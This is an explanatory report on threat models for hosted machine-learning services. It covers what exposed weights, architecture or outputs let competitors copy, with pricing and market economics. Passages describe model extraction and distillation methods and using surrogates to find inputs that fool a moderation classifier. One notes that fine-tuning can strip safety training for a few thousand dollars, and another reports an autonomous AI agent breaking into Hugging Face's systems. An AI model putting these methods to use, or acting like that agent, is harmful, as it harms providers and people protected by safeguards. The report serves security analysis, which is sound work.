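# Threat models for machine learning as a service: what exposed weights, architecture or outputs let a competitor take

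## What a hosted model exposes and how it earns money

Machine learning as a service means selling access to a trained model over a network. A customer sends an input, such as a photograph, a row of figures or a question, and the provider runs the model on it and returns the output. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that customers typically pay per query and can see the inputs and outputs, but not the model's architecture or weights.

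Providers have a commercial reason to keep a model's files private. Training a large model costs a great deal, but copying the finished files costs almost nothing, so a competitor with a good copy could sell the same service without having paid for the training. Providers still have to expose the model's outputs, because those are what customers pay for. A threat model for such a business describes what a competitor can see, what the competitor could build from it, and what the provider would then lose.

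### Inside a small model and a large one

Take a filter that sorts email into spam and not spam. Suppose its designer looks at only two things: the number of links in the message (x₁), and whether the recipient has ever written to the sender (x₂, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no). The filter computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and reports p as the probability that the message is spam. Statisticians call this logistic regression. The form of the calculation, with its two inputs and its weighted sum, is the architecture. The three numbers w₁, w₂ and b are the weights, or parameters. Training is the search for good values: a program runs the formula over thousands of messages that people have already labelled and adjusts the three numbers until the errors are as small as it can make them. If training ends at 0.8, −2 and −1, a message with three links from a stranger gives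 z = 1.4 and p of about 0.80.

Sending that message to the filter is a query. The service might answer "spam" or "spam, 0.80". The number is a confidence score, and its natural logarithm, about −0.22, is a log-probability. The score gives an outsider more information than the label alone, which would be the same for a message that scores 0.80 and one that scores 0.99.

A language model has the same two parts on a much larger scale. Its architecture is the number of layers, their sizes and the connections between them, and its weights are often billions of numbers. The model works on tokens, which are small units of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. OpenAI and other providers also bill by the token. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

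The same model can do the small filter's job. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a tutorial for developers who use Google's Gemini models, Dong (2025) has the model label a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral. The log-probabilities are −0.0214 for neutral, −4.8219 for positive and −5.6293 for negative, or roughly 98%, 0.8% and 0.4%. A customer who received only the label would not learn that "positive" came second or how far behind it was.

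Recent language models also write out their working, called the reasoning trace, before the final answer. The trace can be much longer than the answer, and OpenAI's guide to reasoning models gives a range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. *Thinking*, a documentation page for Anthropic's Claude models, includes a short example that asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The working divides 1071 by 462, leaving a remainder of 147, then divides 462 by 147, leaving 21, and then finds that 21 goes into 147 exactly. The trace is worth more than the answer alone to anyone training another model, because it shows a method that works for any pair of numbers.

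### Three exposures, and the ground between them

A model is most completely exposed when someone else has its weights. Anyone with the weights and architecture can run the model on their own machines for as long as they like. Researchers call this white-box access. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) uses the term for any service that lets users download a trained model in a form they can use locally.

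A competitor who has only the architecture knows how the network is put together but has none of the trained weights. For the spam filter, the architecture is nearly everything, since anyone with a set of labelled emails could find good values for the three weights in seconds. For a large language model, the competitor would still have to assemble the data and pay for the training.

Outputs-only access, also called black-box access, lets a user send inputs to the model and see only its answers. Every paying customer has it, and so does any competitor who opens an account.

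Few real services sit exactly at one of these points. Some of the black-box services that Tramèr and colleagues examined also disclosed the model's class, its training settings or summary statistics of the training data, which goes much of the way towards exposing the architecture. Services that expose only outputs may return a label, a label with a score for each alternative, or an answer with its full working. All of these are black boxes in the strict sense, but they reveal very different amounts. Exposure can also differ between outsiders. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own. A cloud company that manages the serving itself presumably holds a working copy of the model, while its customers see only answers.

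### Recovering the cost of training

A provider spends heavily on a model before it has any customers and earns the money back gradually. In the simplest case, training costs F, the provider charges p per million tokens, and serving a million tokens costs c in electricity and hardware. The provider breaks even after selling F / (p − c) million tokens. For example, if a hypothetical model costs $300 million to train and $4 per million tokens to serve, a provider charging $10 per million breaks even after selling 50 trillion tokens.

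The provider can keep the margin p − c only while customers cannot run the model themselves. If they could run it on rented machines for $5 per million tokens, few would keep paying $10. A provider that cut its price to $5 would have a margin of $1 per million tokens and would need to sell 300 trillion tokens to recover the same outlay. A competitor with a copy of the model would have no F to recover, so it could also undercut the provider. Some customers would still pay a little extra for convenience or reliability, but that premium would be for good hosting, which other companies can also supply.

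Real accounts are harder to read because companies train the next model while they sell the current one. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) gives figures from the prospectus Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing. Revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. In early 2025 the company earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure; by the quarter ending in June 2026 it earned $2.08. Operating income that quarter was $974 million, a margin of 8%, after the cost of training new models. The business now covers its own training costs, but a modest fall in prices with no matching fall in costs would wipe out the operating profit.

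Image-recognition services charged by the query. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (He, Meng and colleagues, 2019) lists Amazon at $1,300 per million queries and Google at $1,500, and customers got back labels and scores, among other things. Providers charge for language models by the token, because one query may need a thousand times as much computing as another. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most expensive general model in the listings of autumn 2026, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to its model page. The small GPT-6 Luna costs a hundredth of that, $0.10 and $0.50, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists that model at $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor, and Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists the cheaper Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20. For all these models, output tokens cost five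 times as much as input tokens.

Customers also pay for reasoning they never read. If a 1,000-token question to Claude Fable 5.2 leads to 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, the input costs 0.8 cents and the output costs 10 cents, 8 of which pay for the reasoning.

Providers sell subscriptions as well as metered access. Anthropic includes Fable 5.2 in its Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans. Since October 2026, OpenAI has let eligible ChatGPT Pro and Business subscribers claim up to $500 a month in credits for metered use. Under a flat fee, each extra query costs the customer nothing until they reach a usage limit, so the provider depends on most subscribers using less than they have paid for.

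### What services let customers see, in 2016 and now

Ten years ago, a customer typically uploaded a data set, the platform trained a model on it, and the customer then paid for predictions or, on some platforms, charged other people for them. Tramèr and colleagues compared five such products. Four were cloud services, and the fifth, PredictionIO, was an open-source framework that users could run themselves.

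| Offering in 2016 | Could users download a trained model? | Could its owner charge others for queries? | Did answers include confidence scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | No | No | Yes |
| BigML | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PredictionIO | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | Yes | Yes |

On Google and BigML, a model's owner could earn fees from users' queries, so the risk was that those users would copy the model. Amazon, by contrast, did not let customers download even the models trained on their own data. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a platform of this kind may recover its training costs from later prediction fees, so the platform itself is at risk if a customer trains a model there, copies it and stops paying.

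The weakness, shown in the last column, was that nearly every service returned precise scores with each label. None seems to have considered those scores part of what it was selling.

The leading providers of language models now train their own models and sell only the use of them. For a while they too returned scores. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) showed developers how to get the log-probability of each output token, along with up to five alternatives. Google introduced the same feature for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, with up to twenty alternatives. Both companies have since released models without it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support log-probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt asked whether their absence was a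 bug, since they still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reply was that the 3-series models no longer return them and that this is intended. Neither OpenAI's release note nor the forum reply gives a reason for the change, so attributing it to fear of copying would be a guess.

The motive for withholding reasoning traces is partly on record. OpenAI never returns its models' raw reasoning, but developers can request a summary and see how many reasoning tokens they were billed for. To continue a conversation, the service can give the customer the reasoning in encrypted form to send back with the next question. OpenAI discards it in some cases, such as when it arrives from another organisation's account, and calls this one of its "safeguards against distillation". Anthropic also has no setting that returns the raw text. A separate model writes the summary, which is off by default on the newest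 Claude models. According to its documentation for the Gemini 3 series, the generation before its newest, Google also limits customers to summaries but charges for the full reasoning.

OpenRouter resells access to many providers' models through one interface. Its guide *Reasoning Tokens* says that most models and providers make their reasoning available, and names OpenAI's o-series as an exception.

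### Extraction and distillation

Model extraction is the use of query access to recover a model's parameters or reproduce its behaviour. The provider's model is called the target, and the competitor's imitation is called the surrogate. A competitor might work out the spam filter's three weights from its scores, as Tramèr and colleagues did with some small models, and would then have the filter itself. Or the competitor might collect a few thousand of the filter's answers and train a quite different model to give the same ones, without learning the weights.

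That second route is a case of distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models, because a small model trained on a large one's answers is often better than the same small model trained without them, and is far cheaper to run than the large one. In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, a voice model it advertised as faster, cheaper and "distilled".

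Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the terms or access rules of the provider whose model supplied the answers. The training procedure can be the same whether or not it is authorised, so a reviewer who learns that a rival trained its own model by distillation still has to find out whose outputs the rival used and on what terms it obtained them.

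## Deciding what would count as losing the model's value

Before a provider can judge an exposure, it has to specify what it could lose more precisely than "the model", because a rival may take most of a model's income without having its weights, or have the weights and take very little of the income. A hosted model's value has at least five parts: training cost not yet recovered, the margin on each query, lead time over rivals, knowledge taken from private data, and the service around the model.

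### The parts of the value

The cost of developing a model includes more than computing. Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, also counts collecting, cleaning and labelling data, and the expertise needed to tune the training. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, add that the search for a good design often costs more than the final training run. Published figures for single runs are therefore a poor guide to a model's total cost. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cites estimates of $79 million for GPT-4's computing and $5.6 million for DeepSeek R1's base model. The second figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and analysts later doubted DeepSeek's claims about its costs.

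Only the part of this cost that the provider has not yet earned back is at risk. Epoch AI, a research group, used press reports to estimate Anthropic's spending in 2025. After paying $2.7 billion for computing to serve customers, the company had about $1.8 billion of revenue left to put towards its $4.1 billion training bill. The other $2.3 billion had to come from later sales or investors.

A provider recovers its training cost through the margin on each query, so a reviewer who adds the training cost to the lost margin counts the same money twice. Margins vary a good deal. Epoch AI put the gross margin on OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 30%, while Anthropic's prospectus showed that it earned about twice its computing costs in the quarter ending in June 2026. A customer who builds a copy stops paying the provider, but a competitor who sells one also lowers the price the provider can charge its remaining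 customers. With the $10 price and $4 serving cost of the earlier example, losing a tenth of the traffic reduces the provider's margin by a tenth, but cutting the price by a tenth reduces it by a sixth.

Lead time is the period in which nobody else can sell an equally good model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) complains that rivals can use the company's outputs to gain abilities far faster and more cheaply than they could develop them alone. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) adds that overseas laboratories have used the method extensively to keep pace with American ones. Anthropic is an interested party, but the loss it describes is easy to express in money. Suppose a lead earns a provider an extra $20 million a month, and copying lets a rival catch up in five months instead of twelve. The provider loses $140 million,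 even if the rival's model is not much like its own.

Leads can also be very short. The Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best available, on 16 July 2026. According to Taboga, Anthropic overtook it a few days later with Claude Opus 5. A copy that takes six months to build may arrive after better models have overtaken the original, though it could still undercut the provider's older, cheaper models.

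Private data also gives a model some of its value. Every provider collects customers' conversations, corrections and signs of satisfaction, and Taboga points out that rivals cannot simply buy these. A competitor might copy the skill that a model learned from such data without seeing any of the records. The records might also leak. Zhao and colleagues list reconstruction of the training data among copiers' goals, and Tramèr and colleagues found that kernel logistic regression models contain individual training examples, so a successful copy reveals them. If the records are medical, most of the harm falls on the patients and would not be counted in lost sales.

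Customers also pay for the service around the model. Taboga divides this service into five components: the software that prompts the model and handles its failures, the tools it can use, the search systems that give it current information, the computers that run it, and guarantees about security, reliability and support. Publishing the weights transfers none of these. Share prices around the release of Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had promised to publish, are consistent with this account. Between 15 and 17 July, shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that depend heavily on their models, fell by 35.1% and 17.1%. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have many other businesses, fell by 0.7% and 1.3%. Other news also moved markets on those days, and Taboga does not claim that the release caused the difference.

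The service is not a permanent defence. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled roughly 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, although they cost around six times as much as open ones. By late July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American laboratories had 23% of the traffic. The two figures use different definitions, and those laboratories' own traffic had grown, but many customers had evidently found the cheaper models good enough.

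### How close a copy has to be

Jagielski and colleagues grade copies by how closely they match the target. The highest grade is an exact copy, with the same architecture and weights. Someone who steals the model's files has an exact copy, but someone who can only send queries cannot be sure of getting one, because different weights can produce identical answers. For example, many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A unit that doubles its input, applies ReLU and triples the result computes 3 × ReLU(2x). A unit that multiplies its input by 6 and then applies ReLU computes ReLU(6x), which is the same for every x, so no query could tell the two units apart.

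The next grade is functional equivalence, which means the copy gives the same output as the target model for every input. Their weights may differ, but nobody could tell the two apart from their outputs. Researchers usually settle for slightly less. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) calls two models (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent if their outputs differ by no more than a fraction ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the outputs must be within 0.1% of each other at least 99% of the time. The paper assumes the copier knows the architecture, can send any input and receives the raw output at high numerical precision, which is much more than a text-only service provides.

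Fidelity is less demanding. It is the probability that the copy and the target give the same answer to an input drawn from some chosen set:

fidelity = Pr[Ô(x) = O(x)]

Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, compute agreement between the copy and the target as the share of inputs in a reference set on which their outputs match. The result depends heavily on the choice of set. When Jagielski and colleagues trained copies on the target's own training images, which were small pictures of clothing, the copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of images altered to fool the target and 60.2% of random inputs. Training involves chance, in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so even a copier with the right data ends up with a somewhat different model.

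The easiest goal is task accuracy, Pr[Ô(x) = y], the probability that the copy Ô gives the correct answer y for an input x. This measure doesn't depend on the target's answers, so a copy can score higher than the original.

| Grade of copy | Value most at risk |
|---|---|
| Exact parameters | Unrecovered training cost, margin and lead time, as well as any private data that the weights retain |
| Functional equivalence | The same, since the copier has a working model whose internals it can inspect for traces of private data |
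| High fidelity | Margin where customers want a drop-in replacement; privacy; the security of whatever the model guards |
| Comparable task accuracy | Margin, lead time and unrecovered training cost; skills learned from private data, though not usually the records |

No grade includes the service around the model. With language models, an attacker can also choose how much to copy. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) separates attempts to copy a model's general ability from attempts to copy one targeted ability. A rival that wants to sell a coding assistant doesn't need to match the target's ability to write poetry. Matching the target's exact wording would also be pointless, because the target may word the same answer differently next time.

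### Two accurate models that often disagree

Suppose a service sorts photographs of goods into several categories, some of which an online marketplace bans. The target model is right on 90% of photographs and a competitor's surrogate is right on 88%, but the two give the same answer on only 85%.

| | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target right | 82% | 8% |
| Target wrong | 6% | 4% |

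On 3% of photographs both models choose the same wrong category, and on another 1% they choose different wrong ones. Fidelity is therefore 82 + 3 = 85%. It can't be calculated from the two accuracy figures alone, which are compatible with any fidelity from 78%, if the models never err on the same photograph, to 98%, if the surrogate repeats all the target's mistakes and adds a few of its own.

A competitor selling the surrogate has little reason to care that it disagrees with the target on 15% of photographs. Only the target is right on 8% of all photographs and only the surrogate is right on 6%, so customers see two more mistakes per hundred, which many would accept for a lower price.

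A seller who wants to slip banned goods past the target might use the surrogate to guess which photographs the target will misclassify. The surrogate is wrong on 12% of photographs, but the target makes the same mistake on only 3%, so three guesses in four fail. The surrogate also misses most of the target's weak points, since the target is wrong on 10% of photographs and the surrogate reproduces only 3 of those 10 percentage points. The clothing experiment suggests that the match would be worse still on photographs altered to deceive. Jagielski and colleagues call this second motive reconnaissance, as opposed to theft, and fidelity matters for reconnaissance. Still, a provider should not take much comfort from the 85% agreement, because a guess that works one time in four may be good enough if failed attempts carry no penalty.

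### Misreading a resemblance

A reviewer who measures only fidelity can badly misjudge the commercial loss. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that a surrogate can match an inaccurate target very closely. If a target is right 60% of the time, a surrogate with 98% fidelity is right between 58% and 62% of the time, and there may be no market for either. The surrogate in the photograph example has much lower fidelity but could take customers. Ordinary test data can also misrepresent fidelity. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit models' explanations of their decisions, warns that such data may never reach some branches of a decision tree, a model that applies a series of yes-or-no tests. It recommends also testing on uniformly sampled inputs before claiming that someone has recovered a model's full function.

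Treating any resemblance as theft is a worse error, because it leads to false accusations. If the two photograph models made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong on 1.2% of cases (10% of 12%), but both are wrong on 4%. Two honestly built models would also share mistakes, because they learn from similar data and some photographs are hard for any model, so the higher figure does not prove theft.

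Boenisch lists a low rate of false alarms among the requirements for any hidden mark meant to prove ownership. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) sets the same requirement for tests that detect distilled language models, and reports a p-value, the probability that an innocent model would produce a result at least as strong. Even so, a provider that tests 300 innocent models and accuses every one with a p-value below 0.01 should expect to accuse about three. A true positive also does not show whether the developer had permission to distill the original model.

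### Why a number of queries is not enough

The quality of a competitor's copy depends on what the competitor can send to the service and what it gets back. Studies of extraction often reduce this to the number of queries. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses three parameters, (Q, D, P). Q is the query budget, the total number of calls the copier can make. D is the data budget, the number of distinct inputs it has available. P is the interface profile, which covers what the service accepts, how it processes the answers and what it returns.

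Two copiers who can each make 20,000 calls may use them differently. One asks 20,000 good questions once each, which covers more ground. The other has only 5,000 good questions, and asks each four times and keeps the best answers to get more reliable results. A report of "20,000 queries" would describe both. Repeating a question costs only the fee, but writing a new one that draws out something useful takes work. A copier with more questions than calls must instead choose which ones are worth asking.

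An experiment by Jagielski and colleagues shows how much a copier's own data can matter. On small photographs of house numbers, a copier that made 4,000 queries and trained only on the answers reached 94.3% accuracy. Another made only 250 queries but also trained on tens of thousands of unlabeled images, and reached 95.8%. The target's accuracy was 97.4%. A cap of 1,000 queries per customer would have stopped only the first copier, whose copy was less accurate.

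How much a copier gets from each query depends on what the service lets customers control and what it returns. Some services let a customer write the opening words of the model's answer or set how much randomness the model uses in choosing tokens. Filtering or shortening the answer gives a copier less, while including log-probabilities and records of the tools the model used gives them more.

Counting queries also understates what a copier gains when the service explains its decisions. Aïvodji and colleagues studied services that answer a refused loan application with a similar one that the model would approve. The copier gets two labelled examples from one query, and the second lies close to the line between refusal and approval, where examples are most informative. *SoK* adds that a service may run its model many times to produce one explanation, so researchers should say whether they are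 counting the customer's requests or the model's runs.

Libon and colleagues found that their verdict on one published defence depended on the query budget and a single feature of the interface. They recommend basing the budgets on what a copier could afford, given its next-best alternative, such as training a comparable model from scratch.

### What the competitor must still supply

Libon and colleagues treat everything the copier does on its own machines as free, including filtering the answers and training the surrogate. That makes sense for testing a defence, because the provider cannot control those machines. An estimate of commercial loss has to put the costs back. For each exposure, a reviewer should ask what a competitor would still need before it could take the provider's customers:

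- Data: inputs to send to the target, or labelled examples if the competitor has to train without the target's answers.
- Computing power to train the surrogate, or to adapt a model it already has.
- Skill in preparing data, training and testing. Knowing something about the target helps here, for example that its maker started from a particular public model.
- Hardware to serve the model to paying customers. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because demand exceeded its capacity, according to Taboga.
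- The legal right to use and sell the result. Banks, hospitals and public bodies often want a supplier they can hold liable under contract, and a company whose right to its own model is in dispute will find it harder to satisfy them.

What counts as losing the model's value depends on the competitor as well as on what is exposed. A large cloud company already has the hardware, engineers and customers, and may lack only the model and the right to use it. A start-up given the same weights would still need nearly everything else.

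## If competitors obtain the weights

A competitor that obtains a model's weights has an exact copy of the model and can run it without the provider. The architecture normally comes with the weights, because weights are useless to anyone who doesn't know which layer each one belongs to.

### What the holder can do

The weights are a file, and running the model begins with loading that file into a server's memory. Zhipu AI's model GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At one byte per parameter, that makes a file of 753 gigabytes, which the holder has to spread over several chips. If the server costs H dollars an hour and produces s tokens per second for all its users together, the cost per million tokens is

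c = H / (0.0036 × s)

The serving cost in the earlier example, $4 per million tokens, is based on a server that rents for $36 an hour and produces 2,500 tokens per second, or 9 million an hour.

The holder can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on new examples so that it does one job better. Full retraining would adjust every weight, but methods that need less computation leave the original weights unchanged and learn a small correction. One common method, low-rank adaptation, replaces a table of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin tables. If W is 8,000 by 8,000, it contains 64 million numbers. If B is 8,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,000, together they contain 256,000, or 0.4% as many. When a provider sells fine-tuning as a service, the tuned model stays on the provider's machines and earns it fees, whereas a holder of the weights keeps the tuned model.

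A competitor can compress the copy to make it cheaper to run. The simplest method, quantisation, rounds each weight to fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, where each weight can take only one of 16 values. The answers usually get slightly worse, but the model fits on much cheaper hardware. The competitor could therefore sell a smaller, cheaper version that the provider has chosen not to offer.

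Hosted services return few log-probabilities or none, but someone who runs the model can read one for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, at every step and for any text. This is excellent material for distillation. The holder trains a smaller model to minimise

Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the original gives to token i and qᵢ is the smaller model's. The sum is zero only when the two agree on every token, so the smaller model learns how the original ranks the wrong answers as well as which answer it prefers. The holder also sees the full reasoning trace. And it can calculate exactly how a small change to an input would change the output, which is the most direct way to find inputs that fool the model.

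Finally, the holder can remove the provider's restrictions. Filters that run on the provider's servers are not in the weights file. The provider may also have trained the model to refuse certain requests, but further training can undo that. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China (2026) puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from a recent Zhipu model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

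Some of the demand for unrestricted models is legitimate. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data sets. *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, an article in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, recounts that American models refused to help the security team because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead.

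### What the weights leave out

Weights may retain fragments of the training data, but nobody can recover the full data set from them. Zhipu lets anyone use GLM-5.2's weights, even commercially, but has not disclosed the training data or methods specific to that model. A competitor with the weights can train the model further but cannot repeat the original training with better data or a larger network, which is how a developer usually makes the next version.

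Stolen weights go out of date quickly. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its traffic. None of the ten had existed in February, so a competitor that stole a leading model then would have had one outside the top ten by December.

Weights can remain valuable to a competitor after newer models are released. Customers who have tested a product with one model are slow to change it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B still in regular use after the company had released newer models. Weights can also help a rival train its own next model. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards, works badly if the model never succeeds at first. Stratechery reports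 that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used Chinese models to get past this stage.

Low serving costs are harder to copy. The hourly rent in the formula above is the same whether or not the server is busy, so if a shortage of customers halves the output to 1,250 tokens per second, the cost doubles to $8 per million tokens. A large provider can keep its machines busy by pooling requests from many customers, and its engineers have had months to make the model run faster.

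Very large models are also hard to run and fine-tune. In Lambert's *Open models recap*, a podcast recorded in July 2026, Florian Brand estimated that merely loading Kimi K3 would take a full node of Nvidia B300s, typically eight chips in one server. Lambert guessed that outsiders might need a month longer than usual before they could fine-tune and use the model at scale. Brand was more optimistic about basic availability, because developers now give some hosting companies the weights and software before release.

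Stratechery concludes that free weights save a company the cost of research, but every answer still costs money to produce. When the article appeared, Kimi K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, against $5 and $30 for OpenAI's Sol. Kimi reportedly needed many more tokens for the same work. If it needed twice as many output tokens, its price advantage on output would disappear.

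That is a good reason for OpenAI not to panic about Kimi, but it wouldn't apply to a stolen copy of Sol, which would need exactly as many tokens as the original. The thief would be at a disadvantage only in its software, its machines and how busy it could keep them.

A competitor also has to find customers, and Stratechery observes that people tend to stay with the coding tool they started with. This habit protects the provider less against a large customer with its own engineers, because that customer can run the model itself if it obtains the weights.

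### What hosts charge for the same weights

The market for models with published weights shows what happens to prices when anyone can serve a model. Demirer and colleagues had observed 27 hosting companies on OpenRouter by November 2024 and 90 by December 2025. Most closed models had a single host, but 14 open models had at least ten each.

Demirer and colleagues also compared prices for the same model at different hosts, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). It was usually close to zero for closed models with more than one host, probably because contracts with the developer fix the price, but it reached 1.7 for open models. The comparison is useful because models in both groups have several hosts, and the main difference is whether the developer controls who holds a copy.

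The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) recorded similarly wide gaps for two of Meta's Llama models. Recent figures from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, show less variation among the cheapest hosts of Moonshot's Kimi models.

| Model | When | Blended price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Winter 2024–25 | $0.20 at the cheapest host, about $0.70 at the median, $2.90 at the dearest |
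| Llama 3.1 405B | Winter 2024–25 | $0.90 at the cheapest host, about $3.50 at the median, $9.50 at the dearest |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | $0.90 to $1.07 at the five cheapest of 15 hosts |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | $2.31 at each of the three cheapest of seven hosts, including Moonshot |

A blended price combines input and output prices in an assumed proportion. The older and newer figures use different proportions, so the Llama prices are not comparable with the Kimi prices.

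Hosts may charge different prices for the same weights because their services differ. Demirer and colleagues found that, for the open models they studied, about 14% of hosts' listings were more than five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model, and faster hosts tended to charge more. Li and colleagues, who run a service that routes requests between hosts, found that speed and reliability varied more than listed prices, which tended to stay close to the developer's. Even so, choosing a host for each request cut the cost of one Alibaba model by 37.8% compared with buying from the developer.

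Other companies with a model's weights can charge less than its developer. Zhipu charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, while OpenRouter's *Z.ai* page lists a host with a discounted tier at $0.45 and $1.44, about a third as much. Discounts on Kimi K3 are smaller. DeepInfra, a hosting company, charges $2.85 per million input tokens against Moonshot's $3.00, and Doubleword's *Kimi K3* page lists $3 and $15 for immediate answers and half that for answers overnight. One possible reason is that fewer companies can serve Kimi K3 well, because it has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.2.

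The price of a closed model could fall further if competitors obtained its weights. MIRI used the lowest price for each open model as a rough guide to its serving cost, and estimated from this that OpenAI had sold the original GPT-4 at between one and ten times what it cost to run. The method assumes that the cheapest hosts at least break even, which they may not.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that open models generally cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. That figure doesn't apply to a leak, because it compares different models, and the benchmarks may miss qualities that customers pay for. Reputable hosts would also hesitate to serve stolen weights, so a leak should lower prices less than a deliberate release of the same model.

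### Products built on another company's weights

The House committees' investigation shows how much a business can do with weights it has not paid for. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Both companies told investigators they had paid the developers nothing.

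An earlier letter from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) quotes Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, as saying that he chose Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the investigators found much the same motives elsewhere, along with the ease of customising the models. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, so their account of the dangers is partisan, but the usage figures come from the companies.

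The fees Alibaba gave up were probably modest. If each of Airbnb's exchanges had used 2,000 tokens, each summary had used 5,000, and Alibaba had charged an average of $1 per million tokens, Airbnb would have paid about half a million dollars a year. The greater danger is a competitor that uses the same weights to sell to many customers.

Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor, was closer to such a competitor. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* describes Cursor's Composer 2 model as reportedly built on open weights from Moonshot. Anysphere already had customers and the software around the model, so Moonshot's weights would have supplied most of what it lacked. It could then sell the result under its own name.

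### Why some companies publish their weights

Giving away the weights can be profitable even for a provider that earns its money from queries. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-period economic model to show when openness is profitable. In the first period, a developer sets a fee and decides how much to disclose. A second company, the deployer, adapts the developer's model for an application and gains experience with it. In the second period, a rival developer arrives, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

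Disclosure helps the developer at first by making the model easier to adapt, which increases its use. It can hurt the developer later, because the deployer can reuse the published tools and settings with the rival's model. The deployer's experience with the developer's model counteracts this by making it cheaper to stay with that model.

Suppose the two models are otherwise equally attractive. The deployer's experience with its current model would save it $2 million if it stayed, and published material would save it $3 million if it switched, so it switches. If the developer had published less and switching saved only $1.5 million, the deployer would have stayed.

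Xu and colleagues find that the developer's best strategy depends on how much the deployer learns from using the model:

- Harvest, when it learns little. Keeping the deployer would cost too much, so the developer discloses everything, charges a high fee and lets the deployer leave.
- Defend, when it learns more. The developer keeps the high fee but restricts disclosure to make switching harder.
- Dominate, when it learns a great deal. The developer charges a low fee and discloses more than under Defend, though not everything. The low fee encourages use, the deployer gains enough experience to stay, and the developer earns its money in the second period.

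Openness therefore falls and then rises as learning becomes more important. In this theoretical model, compulsory disclosure may also, surprisingly, lead the deployer to adapt the AI model less if the developer would otherwise have chosen Dominate. The developer can no longer hold on to the deployer, so it raises its fee in the first period.

DoorDash estimated that it would take six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, which is the kind of lock-in the theory depends on. But the theory assumes that the deployer pays a fee for every use, even under full disclosure, whereas DoorDash and Airbnb paid none. The theory applies best to companies that publish weights and then sell hosting or support, as Alibaba does through its cloud business.

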